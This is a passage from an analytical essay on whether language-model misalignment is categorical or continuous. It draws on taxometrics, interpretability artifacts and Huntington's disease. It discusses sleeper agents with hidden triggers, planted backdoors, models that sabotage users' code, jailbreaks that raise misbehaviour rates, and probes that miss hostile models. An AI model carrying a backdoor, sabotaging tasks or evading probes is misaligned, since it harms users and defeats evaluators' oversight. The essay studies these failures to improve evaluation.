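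A misbehavior rate of 10 percent corresponds to log-odds of about −2.2, which is 0.73 standard deviations below the mean. About 23 percent of a bell curve lies below that point, and another 23 percent lies above the point for a rate of 90 percent. So about 46 percent of the models misbehave less than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of the time. Only about 11 percent misbehave between 40 and 60 percent of the time, although that range is as wide as the two outer ranges combined.

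This happens because converting log-odds to rates shrinks differences near 0% and 100%, as in the earlier steering example. The more the models differ, the more of them have rates near those extremes.

| Standard deviation of the log-odds | Models under 10% or over 90% | Models between 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 31% |
| 1.41 | 12% | 23% |
| 2 | 27% | 16% |
| 3 | 46% | 11% |

The histogram of rates gets a second peak once the variance of the log-odds, σ², exceeds 2. To see why, note that the height of this histogram at p is the height of the bell curve at x divided by p(1 − p), which corrects for the squeezing. Setting its slope to zero gives

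x = σ² tanh(x/2)

One solution is always x = 0, the midpoint. Near zero, the right side rises with a slope of σ²/2, so there are other solutions only if that slope is greater than 1. With a standard deviation of 3, the other solutions are close to −9 and +9. The peaks are therefore at rates of about 0.01 and 99.99 percent, and the midpoint is the lowest part of the histogram.

Plotting the log-odds would remove the split. Keeping the raw scores would not, because no grader's cutoff is involved here. Researchers would usually have to calculate the log-odds from the probabilities the model assigns to prepared answers, since estimating a rate of 0.01 percent by sampling takes tens of thousands of answers.

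The split also depends on how tempting the test is. If a milder test lowers every model's log-odds of misbehaving by 4, about 73 percent of the same models misbehave less than 10 percent of the time, and only 2 percent misbehave more than 90 percent of the time. The histogram then has one large cluster and a long, nearly flat tail. A researcher testing the same models could find two equal groups using one set of prompts, and a single group with a few outliers using another.

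Squeezing can't explain every split, though. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained from different random seeds on tasks such as grammatical generalization and multiple-choice questions. Performance could fall into two groups across seeds, even when measured with continuous loss metrics. As models grew, the odds of a training run landing in each group changed continuously, even where a performance metric seemed to jump. The paper studied capabilities, not misalignment, but a population of misaligned models could have the same combination of distinct groups and continuously changing odds.

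### Switches inside, a bell curve outside

Suppose each model contains 100 independent switches. Each switch is on in 20 percent of models, and when it is on, the model fails one particular question in a 100-question safety test. Every cause is all-or-nothing, but the histogram of total failures is a single bell-shaped hump, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4. About 74 percent of models fail between 16 and 24 questions.

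Discrete genetic differences can underlie a condition that varies by degree. Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026), in *Categories or dimensions?*, reviewed taxometric studies of neurodevelopmental conditions. They describe ADHD as polygenic, meaning that many genetic variants contribute to it. A person either has a given variant or doesn't, yet all five studies that tested ADHD as a disorder found a dimension rather than a category.

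An auditor who found one of the 100 switches would learn very little about a model's total score, because each switch accounts for only 1 percent of the variance. *A watershed model of individual differences in fluid intelligence* makes a similar prediction about the brain, comparing the causes of this ability to a river's tributaries. Several partly independent causes can contribute to one behavioral dimension, so measurements of many causes should predict it better than a measurement of any single one.

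The switches would be easier to see in the answers to individual questions. If chance played no part in the answers, each model would either always fail a given question or never fail it. But if the switches are independent, the questions are also uncorrelated, and "misalignment" is only a name for the total, with no latent variable behind it. The questions would measure something in common only if the switches tended somewhat to turn on together. A correlation of 0.1 between every pair of switches would raise the standard deviation of the total from 4 to about 13.

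A single switch with a large effect could restore the second group. For example, if an added switch caused 40 extra failures in a tenth of the models, the histogram would have a small second hump near 60. Toffalini and colleagues raise a similar possibility for autism. Some people carry rare genetic variants with large effects, and this might make clinical samples look categorical. A planted backdoor could do the same in a sample of models if the test included its trigger.

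Internal and behavioral evidence can also disagree about which models are alike. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) found that two models with near-identical hostile behavior gave very different probe readings. This difference alone doesn't establish that the models contain different kinds of state, because a probe can miss a signal that drives behavior, as the language probes did with the French trigger.

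### When the tool supplies the structure

Some disagreements between internal and behavioral evidence may come from the measurement methods. The difference-of-means method, for example, returns a direction for any data. Suppose a researcher generates 100 lists of 4,096 independent random numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and randomly splits the lists into two halves. The difference between the halves' averages has a variance of 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04 in each entry, so its length is about √(4,096 × 0.04) = 12.8. If the researcher projects the same lists onto this direction, the halves are about 13 standard deviations apart and the AUROC is 1, even though the data is noise.

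The AUROC falls to 0.5 on new random lists, so researchers test probes on fresh prompts. Real activations have correlated entries, so the effect on them is usually smaller. But success on fresh prompts shows only that two conditions differ. The method measures only position along a line, so it can't reveal a curved path or a third group off to one side.

Sparse autoencoders make stronger assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) finds that an encoder's design restricts the shape of the set of activations on which each feature is active. A feature can respond to a single concept only if that concept occupies a region whose shape the encoder allows. The result therefore depends on whether the design suits the model's concepts, so choosing the right autoencoder to study whether misalignment comes in kinds or degrees requires already knowing part of the answer.

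*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) divides dictionary methods into two families. One treats concepts as directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of nonnegative amounts of a few of them. The other treats concepts as points, or landmarks, and rebuilds each activation as a blend of a few of them. Both can describe the same smooth, curved surface, so a researcher might report a few continuous scales when using directions but a set of types with intermediate cases when using landmarks.

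A tool can also produce plausible features without recovering the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built artificial data from known features. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, despite explaining about 71 percent of the variance. On real activations, they compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The constrained versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behavior, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for the fully trained ones.

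Randomizing the language model instead gives a similar result. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. In many settings, the features seemed about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so it can't contain a learned category of misalignment. Neat on/off features are therefore poor evidence that a model has categories. Korznikov and colleagues' editing scores suggest that researchers should use random features as a baseline even for features that control behavior.

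Clustering behavioral data has the same weakness. According to Toffalini and colleagues, clustering methods impose categories instead of testing for them. Some methods always return as many groups as the researcher requests. Others can return a single group, but they can still give a wrong result because of how the researcher collected the cases.

Toffalini and colleagues simulated such a mistake. They gave everyone a score on one continuous trait and counted those above the 99th percentile as diagnosed. They then combined a random sample of 1,000 people, about 10 of them diagnosed, with 1,000 more diagnosed cases, as a clinic-based study might. Across 1,000 simulated datasets, the median comparison curve fit index was 0.88, which is strong evidence for a category, and it never fell below 0.80. Clustering also selected two groups. When they instead drew all 2,000 people from the general population,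 the median index was 0.47 and clustering selected one group.

The published studies show a similar pattern. Of 31 analyses with evident or suspected mixing of separately recruited groups, 20 found a category, compared with 8 of 54 that probably had no mixing. An AI researcher who found only ten misaligned models in ordinary use and added several hundred made in a laboratory would also be mixing separately obtained groups.

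Researchers can guard against these artifacts by extending the simulated comparisons used in taxometrics to activations. If a tool finds groups about as often in artificial activations that vary continuously as in real ones, the groups aren't evidence of distinct kinds.

### The case for putting mechanism first

Careful researchers with good tools could still find that a population of models varies continuously in its internal mechanisms but falls into two groups in its behavior, or the reverse. They would then have to decide whether internal mechanisms or behavior determine what misalignment is.

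On the mechanism-first view, a category exists when its members share a specific cause that others lack. This view draws on Meehl, who wrote in 1965 that the existence of a class is ultimately a matter of theoretical understanding. His example was a "present-or-absent" cause, such as a germ or a gene. On this account, symptoms can't define a disease because some people with the symptoms don't have it, and those who do may show no symptoms, at least at some stages.

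This argument applies to sleeper agents, which behave harmfully only when a trigger appears. Until then, a sleeper agent is like a person who carries an infection but has no symptoms. Testing it without the trigger would lead researchers to group it with ordinary models, even though it can behave harmfully. If they found the mechanism that links the trigger to the harmful behavior, they could classify the model correctly before it did any harm.

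Internal mechanisms can also distinguish failures that look alike. Two models might write insecure code equally often, one because it never learned to avoid vulnerabilities and the other because it learned to sabotage its users. A developer would want to retrain the first and investigate the second, but a classification that ignores the cause gives no reason to treat them differently.

However, an underlying cause may not be discrete. *Reflections on the Relationship Between Psychiatric Genetics and Psychiatric Nosology* (2006) argues that finding genes is unlikely, on its own, to validate categorical psychiatric diagnoses. Even the concept of a gene as a discrete entity is in doubt, so it may not provide the firm foundation that psychiatrists want. Features in a neural network raise a similar difficulty, because what counts as one feature depends partly on the dictionary that researchers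 train.

### The case for putting behavior first

On the behavior-first view, "misaligned" describes what a system does, so patterns in behavior should determine whether misalignment comes in kinds or degrees. Meehl's work also supports this view. In *Bootstraps taxometrics*, Meehl (1995) asks whether the latent structure of "phenotypic indicator correlations" consists of categories or dimensions. A phenotype is an organism's observable traits, so the question is about what can be observed. The 1965 report also allows a reader who distrusts hidden causes to drop them and sort individuals so that the indicators have the right statistical relationships.

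The practical argument for judging by behavior is that harm comes from what a model does. If two models give dangerous medical advice equally often in every situation, including untested ones, a hospital has no reason to prefer the one whose internal state looks less hostile. And if an internal difference never affects behavior, it is hard to see why anyone should call it a difference in alignment.

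A continuous cause also doesn't prove that behavior is continuous. Toffalini and colleagues discuss evidence that similar genetic influences affect autistic traits throughout the population and at the extreme. They consider this compatible with a continuous liability, but note that continuous causes don't by themselves establish that the traits are continuous. By the same reasoning, the two behavioral groups of models would still be real even if the log-odds inside the models lay on a smooth scale. A user who picks a model at random from the population in the first example will tend to get one that nearly always behaves well or one that nearly always behaves badly.

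This view depends on evidence that evaluators don't have. They see a model's behavior in a few thousand situations, but the model may later face billions. They also rarely have enough models to tell distinct categories from a continuum. Defenders can fairly reply that these problems limit what evaluators know, not what misalignment is. Evaluators still need some way to predict untested behavior, though, and internal evidence is one of the few candidates.

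### Different answers at different levels

On the level-relative view, a population can be categorical in one respect and continuous in another. *Kinds versus continua*, a review of statistical models in psychiatry, argues in its abstract that the categorical and continuous hypotheses are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. Some models allow variation within groups, and others let a case belong partly to several groups. In models based on dynamical systems, a construct can be continuous for some individuals and categorical for others.

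The switch equation from the discussion of hysteresis shows how that last possibility could arise. In a more general form, dx/dt = u + ax − x³, a sets how strongly the state reinforces itself. The equation still describes a switch when a is positive, but when a is zero or negative, x has only one resting value for each u and changes smoothly. If a varied between language models, the same harmful training could push some models across a boundary and move others along a scale.

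Meehl also allowed for classifying one population in several ways. He wrote that there are as many taxa as there are sets of properties with the right statistical pattern. So a set of models could have a real boundary for backdoors and none for sycophancy.

A critic can object that if every result fits some level, saying "both are right" avoids the question. Defenders of this view can answer the objection only by specifying in advance which cases they are sorting, by what property, and what result at that level would prove them wrong.

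### A test case from medicine

Huntington's disease is a good test of the three views because it comes close to Meehl's example of a category with a genetic cause. The disease destroys neurons and gradually impairs movement, thinking and mood. It results from too many consecutive repeats of the DNA letters CAG in the *huntingtin* gene. People usually inherit 15 to 30 repeats, while everyone with the disease inherited at least 36 (Kashin, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *A shared DNA-repeat toxicity threshold*).

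Huntington's disease is also unusually predictable in who develops it. In most single-gene diseases, some people with the harmful variant never develop the condition (Jenkins, 2024, *How do stochastic processes and genetic threshold effects explain incomplete penetrance*). In Huntington's, everyone with 40 or more repeats develops clinical features, according to *The Clinical Features and Progression of Late-Onset Versus Younger-Onset*.

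Even in Huntington's disease, the cause is a matter of degree. *The clinical phenotype of carriers of intermediate alleles in the huntingtin gene* describes repeat length as a spectrum, with reduced risk between 36 and 39 repeats. Symptoms can begin at any age from 2 to 85. More repeats generally mean earlier symptoms, but repeat length explains only about 60 percent of the variation in age of onset. In *Huntington's Disease and Huntington's Disease‐like 2 (HDL2) in Martinique*, three people who all had 40 repeats developed symptoms at 42, 58 and 73.

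Single neurons show both gradual change and a threshold in Huntington's disease. Kashin and colleagues measured repeat length and gene activity together in more than 130,000 cell nuclei from the brains of people with the disease. They propose that repeats lengthen inside each neuron throughout life, slowly at first and then faster after about 90. At about 150 repeats, the neuron's gene activity starts to change. The changes grow as the repeats lengthen further, and the neuron eventually dies. *The breaking point where repeat expansion triggers neuronal collapse in Huntington's disease* (Flower and Tabrizi, 2025) discusses an earlier study of another brain region, in which neurons were healthy for more than 96 percent of their lives.

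Different neurons reach 150 repeats at different times, and some never do. In one part of the cortex, 43 percent of one type of neuron had more than 100 repeats at death, compared with 0.5 percent of another type. Many abrupt changes in single cells can therefore add up to a gradual decline in the person.

| Level | What varies | Apparent structure |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited gene | Number of repeats at birth | A scale, with a narrow zone of uncertain risk at 36 to 39 |
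| Neuron, up to about 150 repeats | Lengthening of the repeats over decades | Gradual |
| Neuron, at about 150 repeats | Start of harmful changes in gene activity | A threshold |
| Brain | Share of neurons past the threshold | Gradual |
| Person | Age of onset and severity of symptoms | Gradual |

Researchers still disagree about some steps. *Cell-type-specific CAG repeat expansions and toxicity of mutant Huntingtin* reports that lengthening repeats alone may not explain which cells are vulnerable. Flower and Tabrizi respond that the study's method can't detect very long repeats and that it pooled many cells, so the average could hide a few extreme ones.

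### How each view handles the disease

Huntington's disease fits the mechanism-first view in one important way. A healthy 20-year-old with 42 repeats is in a very different position from a sibling with 20 repeats, and the difference is visible only in the gene. But the gene contains only a number of repeats, and researchers used outcomes to locate the boundary. They know that 40 matters because they have seen who falls ill.

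Defenders of mechanism can reply that the outcomes used to locate a boundary may be internal too. Researchers found the 150-repeat threshold by looking at gene activity inside neurons, without assessing how patients moved or felt. *Phenotypic heterogeneity in human genetic diseases* describes how a threshold can turn a continuous difference in a critical factor into qualitatively different outcomes. For a language model, the equivalent would be a level of the toxic persona feature at which later layers begin to compute something different. The boundary would then be in the computation, even though the feature varied continuously.

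Any test of symptoms would group the healthy 20-year-old with people who don't carry the disease, which is an obvious problem for the behavior-first view. The best defense of that view is to observe people for longer. Over a long enough life, people with 40 or more repeats develop the disease and people with 20 do not, so behavior gives nearly the same boundary as the gene. Until then, a patient's care depends on symptoms, because a doctor can't tell from a count of 40 repeats whether someone needs help walking at 45.

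This reply works better for a disease than for an AI model. Physicians have been able to study many patients over their whole lives, but a developer must decide about a model before most of its behavior has happened. The developer can simulate more situations, but can't be sure that they include the one that matters.

The level-relative view is compatible with every row of the table, which makes it look too easy. Its best defense is that mixing kinds and degrees has consequences that neither simple answer has. *Somatic CAG repeat expansion in blood associates with biomarkers of neurodegeneration* mentions a proposal that the disease involves two thresholds, the first in inherited repeat length. If neurons then take decades to reach the second, a treatment that slowed the lengthening could protect a carrier without changing the inherited gene. Flower and Tabrizi think that even a modest slowing,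 begun after symptoms appear, could substantially delay progression. Someone could miss this opportunity by considering only whether a person is a carrier, or might start treatment too late by considering only severity.

### Deciding when the levels conflict

The level-relative view is the most defensible of the three, but a developer still has to know which evidence to act on, and that depends on the decision. For a narrow use that tests can cover well, such as sorting a company's support tickets, the developer should rely on behavioral evidence.

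Internal evidence matters more when the model will face situations unlike the tests. Take two models from the first example with log-odds of −3 and −9. They misbehave 4.7 percent and 0.01 percent of the time, so the original test puts both in the well-behaved group. Suppose a jailbreak adds 4 to the log-odds of each. The first model will then misbehave 73 percent of the time and the second 0.7 percent. We could have predicted this difference from the continuous log-odds underlying their behavior, but not from the group they share.

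How to repair a model also depends on the mechanism. If a population's two groups come from one continuous quantity, a developer can make a model safer by lowering that quantity, and should leave a margin because later training might raise it again. If many independent switches produce a smooth total score, the developer has to repair each one separately, and removing one would barely change the score. The developer can't tell from the score which of these situations applies.

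Internal evidence should count this much only when researchers have shown, by changing the mechanism, that it affects the behavior, and when the result holds up in comparison with random directions or features. Few findings about misalignment currently meet both conditions. Barez and colleagues also say it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the important failures that behavioral methods handle poorly.

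Internal and behavioral evidence shouldn't always count equally when they conflict. If a model behaves well but has an internal state that has caused sabotage in similar models, the developer has good reason to delay its release and test it further. But if a model has just sabotaged a task while its probe reading stayed low, the developer should rely on the behavior and distrust the probe.
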